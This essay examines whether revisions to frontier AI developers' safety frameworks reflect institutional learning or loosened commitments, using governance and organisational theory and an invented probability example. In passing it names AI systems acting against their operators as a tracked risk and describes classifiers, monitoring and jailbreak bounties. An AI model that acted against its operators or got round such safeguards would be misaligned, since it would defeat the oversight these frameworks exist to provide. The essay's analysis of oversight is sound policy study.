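# Revisions of frontier AI safety frameworks: institutional learning or loosened commitments?

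## What safety frameworks promise and how they have been rewritten

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out what it will do if one of its models becomes dangerous enough to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies cover a few extreme risks, mainly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their operators or take over the work of AI research. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to these policies, but developers still choose most of the content and change it often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its RSP in less than three years.

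Some observers think the companies are adjusting their rules as they learn more about a new technology. Others think the companies made promises when these were easy to keep, and are withdrawing them now that keeping them requires sacrifices.

### The parts of a framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) briefly describes the approach that safety frameworks share. A developer identifies the levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, tests for them, and prepares countermeasures in advance.

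A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm by a foreseeable route (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Each level has an alert threshold slightly below it, which signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next scheduled assessment. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each area of risk it tracks.

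The developer runs tests, called evaluations, to find out how much of the ability in question a model has. The developer has to try hard to draw the ability out, because a model that fails a careless test may still be dangerous when a skilled person uses it. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

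Most of the safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help out of the product.

The frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level.

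Together, these parts make an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to take a stated action if a stated capability appears. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact form of it, drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measure of danger and a measure of protection. If the danger measure reaches a given value, the protection measure must reach a value high enough to keep the remaining risk under the stated limit. A developer that cannot raise protection to that value pauses. Actual frameworks are much looser. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The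 frameworks often use words like "severe" and "acceptable" where an aviation standard would use numbers.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what rivals' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In every case, the people who judge compliance work for, or sit on the board of, the company that wants to release the model.

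### A worked example: biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls the matching safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Each level is a set of safeguards for a range of capability, and ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2, which applied to earlier models.

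Suppose Anthropic tests a new model's knowledge of biology. If the model falls well short of the threshold, the ASL-2 safeguards are enough. If it reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to apply ASL-3. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. Vetted users, such as biologists with a legitimate need, can get exemptions. Hired attackers and members of the public who earn bounties look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the filters. Security controls make the model's weights harder to steal. Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise required it to hold the model back if it could not put all these measures in place.

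Anthropic committed to applying stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. It first applied these safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, and in announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that they had proved feasible at reasonable cost. Determining whether a model had crossed the threshold was harder. Anthropic's models had come to pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already out by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution where it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

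So applying even a commitment with a fairly concrete trigger requires judgement. The next threshold up in version 3.4, which covers models that could replace the few world-class specialists whose scarcity now holds back the development of novel weapons, requires more judgement because nobody has a quick test for that ability.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic was the first developer to try it, in September of that year. Anthropic hoped that tying launches to safeguards would push its teams to build the safeguards in time. It also hoped that other companies might copy the policy and that governments might later turn it into law. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google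 DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024.

A few days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, a larger group of developers promised to publish frameworks of their own. Twelve companies now have one, among them Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42. Their scores on SaferAI's 65 criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, since the criteria came from industries with decades of practice. But the frameworks scored low because, as Stelling and colleagues found, many commitments were so vague that a reader could not tell in advance what the company would do, or afterwards whether it had kept the commitment.

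### Provision for revision, and the versions so far

The developers said from the start that they would revise these documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "living document". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the first RSP included a commitment to update the policy regularly. Google DeepMind's first version was also meant to evolve with later research, according to its summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

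In September 2023 language models were essentially chat programs, and Anthropic was writing rules for systems several generations away, so it specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, to fill in later. A developer that left its 2023 text unchanged would also have broken a promise, so revision alone is not evidence of either institutional learning or loosened commitments.

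| Developer | Version | Date | Main content of the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, built on AI Safety Levels |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds and subdivides thresholds |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Changes which insiders ASL-3 security covers |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; separates company plans from industry recommendations |
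| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated AI research |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in external review |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| | 3.4 (current) | 8 July 2026 | Changes the scope and circulation of risk reports |
| OpenAI | 1 | December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 (current) | 15 April 2025 | Revises risk categories and safeguard requirements |
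| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version, built on critical capability levels |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommends security levels for the thresholds |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Redefines thresholds; describes risk assessment more fully |
| | 3.1 (current) | 17 April 2026 | Adds lower, "tracked" capability levels |

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as the newest. Rijo found that version 3.1 was still Google DeepMind's latest in late September, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows that version's division into critical and tracked levels.

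OpenAI's position is less settled. It applied the Critical threshold to a model for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, which linked to the framework of April 2025. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. In late September it was still working on one to codify its new safeguards for training.

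### Learning, loosening or clarification

On the learning interpretation, companies revise their frameworks in response to evidence about risks or about how well the rules worked. Defenders of this view can point to how little anyone knew in 2023, when some thresholds rested on guesses about which abilities would matter and some required tests that nobody yet knew how to run. Keeping a rule that turns out to protect no one takes effort away from safeguards that work, so even lowering a requirement may be responsible. Developers describe their own revisions as learning. Two months before its rewrite, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and said that the new version of its framework would draw on a year of testing, expert feedback and research. When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its framework, it also listed where it had fallen short of version 1.0, which a company trying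 only to loosen its commitments quietly would be unlikely to do.

On the loosening reading, companies revise their frameworks to relax commitments that have become burdensome. The company that pays for a safeguard also writes the rule requiring it, judges whether a model has triggered it, and votes on amendments. The rule places no burden on the company while models are years from the threshold. As they get close, following it may delay a launch and let a rival ship first, so the company then has the most reason to decide that the rule was badly drafted. A technically expert author can nearly always find a respectable reason for a change, and a series of small, well-explained changes can add up to a weaker commitment. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, similarly reported that the April 2025 rewrite opened the way to releases OpenAI had earlier ruled out. Stelling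 and colleagues found that commitments appeared to have weakened at several points without a clear justification.

A single revision can be partly institutional learning and partly a loosening of commitments. A company may look for evidence against a rule because the rule is burdensome, and the evidence it finds may still be sound. A revision can also improve a framework's analysis without making it a strong commitment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the critic's newsletter AI Lab Watch, takes roughly this view of OpenAI's version 2, describing it as "clearly better" than the old text but still not much of a commitment.

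Developers also often claim that a revision only clarifies what they always meant. On this account, no duty has changed, so there is no change for the other two readings to explain. The claim deserves consideration because policies about unprecedented technology contain ambiguous sentences, and it helps everyone if the developer clarifies them before they have to be applied. Anthropic's April 2026 edits are an example. Readers had pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose capabilities and said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the substance.

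Yet in the policy's changelog, Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to that threshold, made to match the underlying intent. The meaning it ruled out would probably have triggered the threshold sooner, because, as Anthropic notes, doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. An outsider could have held the company to either meaning in March but to only one in April. Whether this changed the commitment depends on whether a commitment is defined by what its author intended, which readers cannot check, or by what readers could reasonably rely on.

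Outsiders can see the successive texts, the developers' announcements and changelogs, reports with some passages removed, and which models were released, when, and with what protections. They cannot see the rejected drafts, the board's discussions or the internal estimates of what a safeguard would cost. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without changelogs and stated justifications, external observers cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. Some developers now publish their own changelogs and justifications. How far can public documents and conduct establish whether a duty changed, and whether the reason was evidence or cost?

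## Reflexive governance and what would count as learning

To call a rewrite "learning", we need some idea of what institutional learning looks like. Sociologists and organisation theorists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in environmental policy and large companies. Much of this work is called reflexive governance, meaning governance that examines and revises its own assumptions, aims and effects, as well as its methods.

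### Institutions confronted with their own side effects

The idea goes back to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in *Risk Society* (1992) that industrial societies spend more and more of their effort on dangers that their own industry and science produce. In the nineteenth century, modernisation broke up the feudal order. By the late twentieth, no such outside order remained, and modernisation was dealing with its own consequences, or, in Beck's phrase, "becoming its own theme". He called this reflexive modernisation. On his account, the dangers came from success. Factories and laboratories worked as intended, and their side effects grew until they became a main subject of politics.

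By "reflexive", Beck meant self-confrontation, which can happen to an institution whose leaders never think about it, so the word is slightly misleading because it suggests thought. Feindt and Weiland (2018), introducing a journal issue also titled *Reflexive governance*, quote his later definition, in which a society faces effects that it cannot handle by its own established standards. An AI developer whose models pose risks that ordinary product testing cannot measure is in that position whether or not it learns anything. Beck also expected some of the response to be for show. He wrote that institutions would have to renew their promise of security before a critical public through "cosmetic or real interventions".

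In *Reflexive governance*, the closing chapter of their book on sustainable development, Voß, Kemp and Bauknecht (2006) applied Beck's idea to governing itself. Much of governing, they point out, deals with the unintended results of earlier governing, a condition they call first-order reflexivity. Second-order reflexivity begins when people notice this pattern and change how they handle problems, allowing for uncertainty, disagreement about goals, and the fact that no single actor controls the outcome. For example, a ministry shows first-order reflexivity when it pays to clean up rivers polluted by farms it subsidised, and second-order reflexivity if it then redesigns the way it makes subsidies and brings in the people who live downstream.

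The book proposes that those who govern produce knowledge together with people outside the responsible discipline or department, treat their measures as experiments, and try to anticipate long-term effects. It also proposes that they set goals and carry out measures jointly with the people concerned. The closing chapter adds that the forum should fit the problem, so that a problem that crosses borders is not left to a body whose authority ends at a border.

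In *Precaution, Foresight and Sustainability*, a chapter of the same book, Stirling (2006) distinguishes reflexivity from reflection. As Feindt and Weiland explain it, governance is reflective when those governing consider the full range of features of what they govern. It is reflexive when they also consider the perspectives and values of different actors, and this affects what they do. In Stirling's own definition, which Voß and colleagues quote, people in a reflexive system openly recognise that their appraisals are "contingent and constructed". For instance, the people assessing a project may already be committed to it, and that commitment shapes their assessment.

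The sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give an example in their introduction to the English edition of Beck's book. British farm workers complained that herbicides were damaging their health. The government's Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, searched the scientific literature and found no risk. The workers returned with a thicker dossier of cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotal. Under further pressure, the committee repeated its finding but added that there was no risk as long as people made and used the herbicide under the correct conditions. The workers knew that those conditions hardly existed, because instructions got lost, protective clothing was inadequate, and crews sprayed in the wrong weather to get the job done. The committee had studied the chemical at length without examining its own assumptions about how farms worked, and the people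 who could have corrected those assumptions had no standing in the inquiry.

### The efficacy paradox

The more factors, values and people an institution takes into account, the harder it is for it to decide anything, but leaving them out causes side effects. Voß and colleagues call this the efficacy paradox. They do not think anyone can resolve it, and they describe finding the balance as "more of an art than a science".

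They do sketch some ways of living with it. At one extreme, which they call "problem solving with blinkers", an institution never reopens its definitions and keeps running into unintended consequences. At the other, everything stays open and nobody can act. In between, an institution can inquire widely for a time, settle on one strategy, try it out and revise it later. Or it can run several strategies side by side as experiments, so that it has others to follow if one proves too risky. Safety frameworks mostly settle on one strategy and revise it later. The nearest thing to parallel experiments is the set of frameworks from twelve companies, though nobody designed them as a comparison.

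The chapter does not specify how long a rule should stay closed before its makers reopen it. The theory therefore gives no basis for calling nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years too many or too few, and the revisions have to be assessed by what happened during each reopening.

### How deep a change goes

The American organisation theorist Chris Argyris and his co-author Donald Schön supplied the best-known vocabulary for this. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) defines learning as identifying and correcting errors. A thermostat that turns the heat on or off to keep a room at 68 degrees is doing single-loop learning, because its aim stays fixed. If it could also question whether 68 degrees was the right setting, it would be doing double-loop learning. The education site infed's profile, *Chris Argyris*, quotes the fuller definition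 from 1978, in which double-loop learning corrects an error by modifying an organisation's "underlying norms, policies and objectives".

Argyris thought most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. One of his cases was a large newspaper whose top managers treated each other as rivals. They expected a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system to calm things down. Argyris doubted this but helped them get the technical advice. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained, hidden in the new financial system. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that it had become harder to deal with. Similarly, a developer might improve its safety framework by adding reports, review steps and better definitions without addressing who can overrule a safety finding before a launch.

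He also distinguished people's espoused theory, which they give when asked how they act, from their theory-in-use, which governs their behaviour. A published framework is an almost pure example of espoused theory, so its text, however well revised, cannot establish which theory is in use. Organisational sociologists call a lasting gap between displayed rules and conduct "decoupling".

The profile *Chris Argyris* quotes researchers who say that double-loop learning is all but impossible when much is at stake, which is also when it is most needed. If they are right, such learning would be very hard to achieve when revising rules about catastrophic risk. But the profile also notes that Argyris and his associates did the vast majority of the research on the models of behaviour behind this claim, so it is better to treat the difficulty as likely rather than inevitable.

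The term "double-loop" can also mislead, because it sounds like praise but describes only how deep a correction goes. Suppose a company discovers that one of its promises is driving customers away, and it changes its objectives so as to drop the promise. This fits Argyris's definition, since the company has detected what it regards as an error and modified a norm. The learning reading of safety frameworks also requires evidence about risk or about how the rule worked. Anthropic's version 3.0, which removed the company's pause commitment, could be described as double-loop learning, but that description wouldn't show that the change met this further requirement.

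The political scientist Peter Hall developed a finer scale of policy change in 1993, using British economic policy of the 1970s and 1980s. In a first-order change, officials adjust the settings of an existing policy instrument, such as an interest rate. In a second-order change, they adopt new instruments for the same goals, such as cash limits on public spending. In a third-order change, the goals also change. Hall's example was the shift from fighting unemployment to fighting inflation, which brought new instruments and settings with it.

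Hall also found that officials and experts inside government changed the settings and most of the instruments largely by themselves, while the change of goals came after visible policy failures and a public fight that drew in politicians, the press and the financial markets. In an AI company, the same few executives can change a test's pass mark and the purpose of the whole policy, sometimes in the same document. Outsiders therefore cannot count on a public fight to reveal a change of goals, and have to compare versions of the policy.

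### One revision under each scheme

Suppose a developer requires strict safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60% on a written biology quiz. Within a year every new model scores above 60%, and the required filters are blocking vaccine researchers. The developer replaces the quiz with a laboratory trial in which beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, half of them with the model's help. If the helped group succeeds at least twice as often as the other group, the strict safeguards apply. The stated aim is still to keep beginners from getting significant help with weapons.

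| Scheme | Distinction | Where the invented revision falls |
|---|---|---|
| Voß and colleagues | Meeting the side effects of one's own rules, or changing how one makes rules because of them | First-order reflexivity, since the blocked researchers are a side effect of the old rule. Bringing such researchers into the design of future rules would be a step towards second-order reflexivity. |
| Stirling | Studying the object more fully, or also examining how one's own commitments shape the study | Reflection, since the trial gives a better picture of the danger. Reflexivity would require the developer to consider whether its wish to release influenced its choice of test. |
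| Argyris and Schön | Correcting errors under fixed aims, or also questioning the aims | Single-loop learning. |
| Hall | Change of settings, instruments or goals | Second-order change, with a new instrument for the old goal. |

Small changes to this case would change its classification. If the developer had kept the quiz and raised the pass mark from 60% to 80%, Hall would have called it a change of settings. If it had changed the aim to giving beginners no more help than rivals' models already give, that would have been a change of goals and perhaps also double-loop learning.

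But suppose the laboratory trial takes nine months and the developer may release the model without strict safeguards while it waits. The revision has removed a protection for nine months, yet every entry in the table stays the same. The schemes sort changes by depth and by how people arrived at them. They don't record whether a duty became stronger or weaker, so anyone using them has to check the wording of the rule to find out.

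### Rules written before their object exists

Safety frameworks are also peculiar in that developers write them for models nobody has built yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980: people can still steer a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. One response is anticipatory governance. David Guston, who studies science policy, argues that a society can build the capacity to manage an emerging technology while managing it is still possible. This takes foresight (exploring several plausible futures without relying on any one), public engagement, and social scientists working alongside laboratory researchers.

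On this view an early rule is a provisional guess, and everyone should expect it to change, as Anthropic did when it left its higher safety levels mostly blank. A company that expects to revise its rules can write down beforehand what sort of finding would lead it to do so, and in which direction, so that outsiders can check the revision against it. If the revision follows such a finding, the case that the company learned is much stronger than if it first gives its reason alongside the new text.

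### Openness to revision as a tool of the powerful

Scholars of reflexive governance have long worried that it suits those already in charge. Much of the argument concerns transition management, an approach that tries to steer long-term change, for example in energy supply, through shared visions and experiments. Voß and Bornemann (2011) objected that management-minded versions of the approach neglect "conflict and asymmetric power relations". If goals and rules stay open to revision, whoever is strongest when they are reopened has the best chance of rewriting them. Smith and Stirling (2010), in *The Politics of Social-ecological Resilience and Sustainable Socio-technical Transitions*, likewise ask who governs and whose definition of the system's boundaries counts.

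Evidence supports this worry. In the studies that Feindt and Weiland review, established players tended to dominate transition projects, and when organisers reached out to citizens, better-educated and wealthier people often dominated. Research on Canada's agricultural biotechnology network suggested that members with close ties are unlikely to raise questions that might threaten their relationships. An outside evaluator who depends on an AI developer for early access to its models is in a rather similar position.

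Voß and colleagues, the book's editors, anticipated part of this in 2006, conceding that real reflexive governance includes "opportunistic behaviour, rhetoric and power struggles". They argued that learning does not depend on good faith. As long as people have to defend their positions before a common audience, they cannot safely ignore a relevant point that someone else raises, and even purely tactical arguments improve through contact with opponents. They add that this requires rules of procedure that give different perspectives an equal hearing.

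That is a good reply where ignoring a critic has consequences, as it may for a minister facing a parliament, but it has much less force where nobody can make the governor answer. Feindt and Weiland are less hopeful in any case. They expect any institution powerful enough to steer the process to want "constrained reflexivity at best", and think people who want more will have to defend the space for it against those who benefit from the status quo.

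### What learning should leave visible

We can infer from these works what an outsider should find if a revision came from learning, though none of them contains a test for AI companies.

If learning means correcting errors, a company that has learned can name the error it corrected, such as a test that stopped distinguishing between models, a safeguard that failed or a threshold that nobody could measure. It should have found the error before deciding to change the rule. A revision needs new evidence of this kind to count as learning, but a large company can produce it fairly easily. Results from outside the company, or ones it would have preferred not to get, are stronger evidence.

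The company should also be able to state which assumption it gave up. Argyris recommended that people test their assumptions in public, where others can show them to be wrong. In the invented case, the developer might admit that it had assumed quiz scores predict laboratory skill, and publish the results that changed its mind. Stirling's standard is harder to meet, because the developer would also have to examine how its own release plans had influenced its appraisal. Few institutions manage this. Feindt and Weiland report that even the international arrangements for governing regional seas, which have many of the recommended features, rarely get participants to question their own frame of reference. The lack of such an examination in a developer's account is therefore only weak evidence that the developer has loosened its commitments.

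Outside participation also leaves evidence. *A balancing act*, a study of reflexive governance in cities, turns the theory into questions for case studies, including who takes part in defining the problem and the proposed solutions, and what mechanisms exist to modify strategies. For a safety framework, the useful evidence is a public objection followed by a change in the text or a reason for refusing one. A list of consulted experts is weak evidence without their advice. Outsiders can also influence a revision without sharing in the decision. When readers pointed out an ambiguity in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the company responded, but it alone chose which of the two meanings to keep.

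The direction of revisions also matters. A developer that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten its rules, because some surprises about a new technology will be unpleasant. A thermostat that only ever turned the heat down, whatever the weather, would seem to have stopped responding to the temperature. But counting changes in each direction is too crude a test. A developer that began with very cautious guesses might honestly relax several rules in a row, and one that wanted to loosen its commitments could add strict requirements for models it had no plans to build. Tightening counts as evidence of learning only if it sets the company back at the time, for example by delaying a release.

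### When the governor is also the governed

Beck was writing about whole societies, Voß and colleagues about energy, farming and other fields where ministries, firms, scientists and citizens all have some say, and Hall about a government that voters could remove. These are theories of public governance among many parties, and much of what they describe is missing when one company writes a rule for itself. The company doesn't have to negotiate its goals with anyone, picks its own consultants and decides how much of their advice to publish. Critics can argue with it in the press, but it can amend the rule without answering them. Beck did notice that business and science make decisions that reshape society outside democratic procedures, but he described this as a problem and had no model of how such an arrangement might govern itself well.

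Argyris's ideas apply best because he studied organisations, including companies, from the inside. But he aimed to improve the organisation's own effectiveness. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are outside the company, and an organisation can become very good at learning what serves its own interests without getting any better at protecting outsiders.

The efficacy paradox changes most of all. In public governance, a governor that reopens a question loses some of its ability to act, which discourages it from constantly reopening everything. But a safety framework exists to stop the company from acting in certain circumstances, so reopening a rule can free the company to go ahead with a launch that the old text would have blocked. For the developer, this is closer to a benefit, and any discouragement has to come from a board willing to refuse, a law, or customers and staff who would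 mind.

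## How rules loosen, and what evidence could tell the readings apart

Writers on reflexive governance explain how institutions can learn, but they say less about how rules lose their force. Sociologists of disaster, organisational researchers, and economists who study government promises all describe how people can loosen a rule, or stop following it, without acting in bad faith.

### Deviations that become normal

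On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that hours earlier, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters had warned that cold weather might cause the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, to fail. A presidential commission and the press concluded that NASA managers, short of time and money, had knowingly overridden the engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after ten years of research.

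NASA knew about the O-ring problem before the Challenger disaster. When something went wrong, engineers worked out the cause and fixed it, at one point by adding a heat-resistant putty as extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly depart from a safety norm without disaster until the departure becomes the norm. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* shows that the wording also softened, from "a no-go below 53°F" to "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness", which no one could use to stop a launch.

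People inside such a process may well believe they are learning, because they are collecting evidence and making repairs. But a run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a practice has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time, twenty uses in a row will still go well about two times in three, so twenty successes hardly distinguish it from a safe practice. An AI developer that released several models without a catastrophe might conclude that its thresholds were too cautious. That conclusion could be correct, but the releases would be poor evidence for it.

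Vaughan also found that knowledge about the shuttle was scattered among separate groups, a condition she called structural secrecy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, describes it as a routine effect of specialisation that stops any part of an organisation from seeing all of the organisation's deviations together. In an AI company, the biology testers might accept a shorter trial while the security team exempts more staff from its controls and the policy team softens the wording of a commitment. Each group could reasonably assume that the other protections were still in place.

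If normalisation is at work, revisions should come late, in small steps, and bring the text into line with what staff already do. Structural secrecy should make the developer's own list of changes incomplete, because the people writing it know only about the changes they intended. However, Zhu points out that structural secrecy gives no reason to expect the omissions to be mostly changes that look bad for the company.

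### Rules for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because society expects them to. These rules bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work, and they often hinder it. Close inspection would document this conflict, so organisations let their work diverge from their rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, make inspections ceremonial and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore their cure rates.

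They expected more of this where outsiders have trouble judging what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but an education is much harder to inspect. Safety frameworks are closer to education, since they are supposed to produce the absence of a catastrophe.

Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who keep up the formal appearance are often also committed to making things work in practice, and they called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

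In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson (1986) described how organisations facing demands they cannot all meet can satisfy one group with talk, another with decisions and a third with what they produce. He called this hypocrisy and gave the example of a Swedish city that supported many projects in less than a year but had money for only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 projects and campaigned on building it. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. A month later, the budget left the school out and included four other projects. The city carried out only one of these, a new town hall.

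The politicians in that story changed their own list, but Brunsson stresses that an organization can be hypocritical even if none of its members is inconsistent. This happens easily when different departments handle the talk, the decisions and the production. At an AI developer, the people who draft the framework, the executives who approve a launch and the engineers who apply the safeguards could all be sincere, and the launch decisions and safeguards could still fail to match the framework.

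If a rule is decoupled from practice, meaning that it doesn't govern what a company does, the company has little reason to weaken it. The text can stay strict, or become stricter, whatever the company does. So when a developer loosens its text before doing something the old text forbade, that is some evidence that the text constrained it. Critics tend to draw the opposite conclusion and treat the weakening as proof that the promise was only ever for show.

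Zhu applies decoupling to the developer's announcement of its changes, treating the announcement as the display. In this case decoupling does predict a direction, because it implies that developers will describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not infer intent from such a pattern, because the people who write changelogs may simply be advocates for the new parts.

Meyer and Rowan also describe organisations coping with a rule that doesn't fit the work by promising reform. But an organisation that does this admits that its present structure is inadequate. A developer that drops a safeguard while announcing plans for a better one risks making the same admission, and outsiders can later check whether the better one arrived.

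### Promises that stop being worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can have good reason to depart from its own best plan even if its aims and knowledge stay the same. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents create a similar problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise.

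Kydland and Prescott proved the point with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People make the early decision x₁ with the later policy π₂ in mind. When the second period comes, x₁ has already happened, so the government chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The two terms are the direct effect of the later policy on society and its effect through people's later decisions. A government that could bind itself at the start would include one more term in the sum:

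(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the benefit or harm that the expected policy does by changing people's early decisions. The two plans agree only when this term is zero, which happens if the expected policy doesn't influence early decisions or if those decisions make no difference to society. Otherwise the government will want to change course later. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found the result surprising because it holds even when all households are identical.

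A safety framework can likewise benefit a company before the company has to act on its promises. Researchers may join because of it, legislators may hold off on regulating, and rivals may copy it. By then the company has had much of the benefit, but the burden of keeping the promises is still ahead. If nobody relied on the promises, the company may still regret making them, but Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't apply.

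One way to separate the two readings, based on this argument, is to ask whether the company would still have wanted to make the promise back then, knowing what it knows now. It would not if it has learned that the promise protected no one, but it would if the promise has merely become burdensome. A government that cancelled existing patents would still want future inventors to expect protection. Similarly, a developer whose promise had merely become burdensome would tend to drop the duty for its present models while promising something very similar for future ones. That pattern isn't conclusive, since some safeguards may make sense only for stronger models.

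Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that a deviation would be obvious, and suggested a two-year delay before any change to them took effect. A company that can amend its framework in the week of a launch has no such delay to stop it from loosening a rule that would hold up the launch.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Some evidence, such as a weakened requirement, fits all of these accounts and also fits honest learning. Evidence supports the loosening reading only to the extent that it is more likely under loosening than under learning, however suspicious it looks on its own.

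Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose an observer begins with even odds between the two readings and then sees that a requirement has become weaker. Perhaps this happens in 80% of revisions made to escape a cost. But early rules were often too strict, so perhaps it also happens in 60% of revisions made in response to evidence. The chance that this revision was a loosening is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%,

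which is barely better than a coin toss. Now suppose instead that the company dropped a requirement days before a launch that it would have blocked, and named no new evidence. Say this happens in 60% of loosenings but only 10% of cases of learning. The same calculation gives 86%. This sign is less common among loosenings than the weakened requirement is, yet it says much more, because learning so rarely produces it.

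The starting point matters as well. The same two invented signs lead observers with different prior views to different conclusions:

| Sign | Probability if loosening | Probability if learning | Observer who began at 20% for loosening | Observer who began at 50% | Observer who began at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement became weaker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| Dropped just before a launch, with no evidence named | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 86% | 96% |

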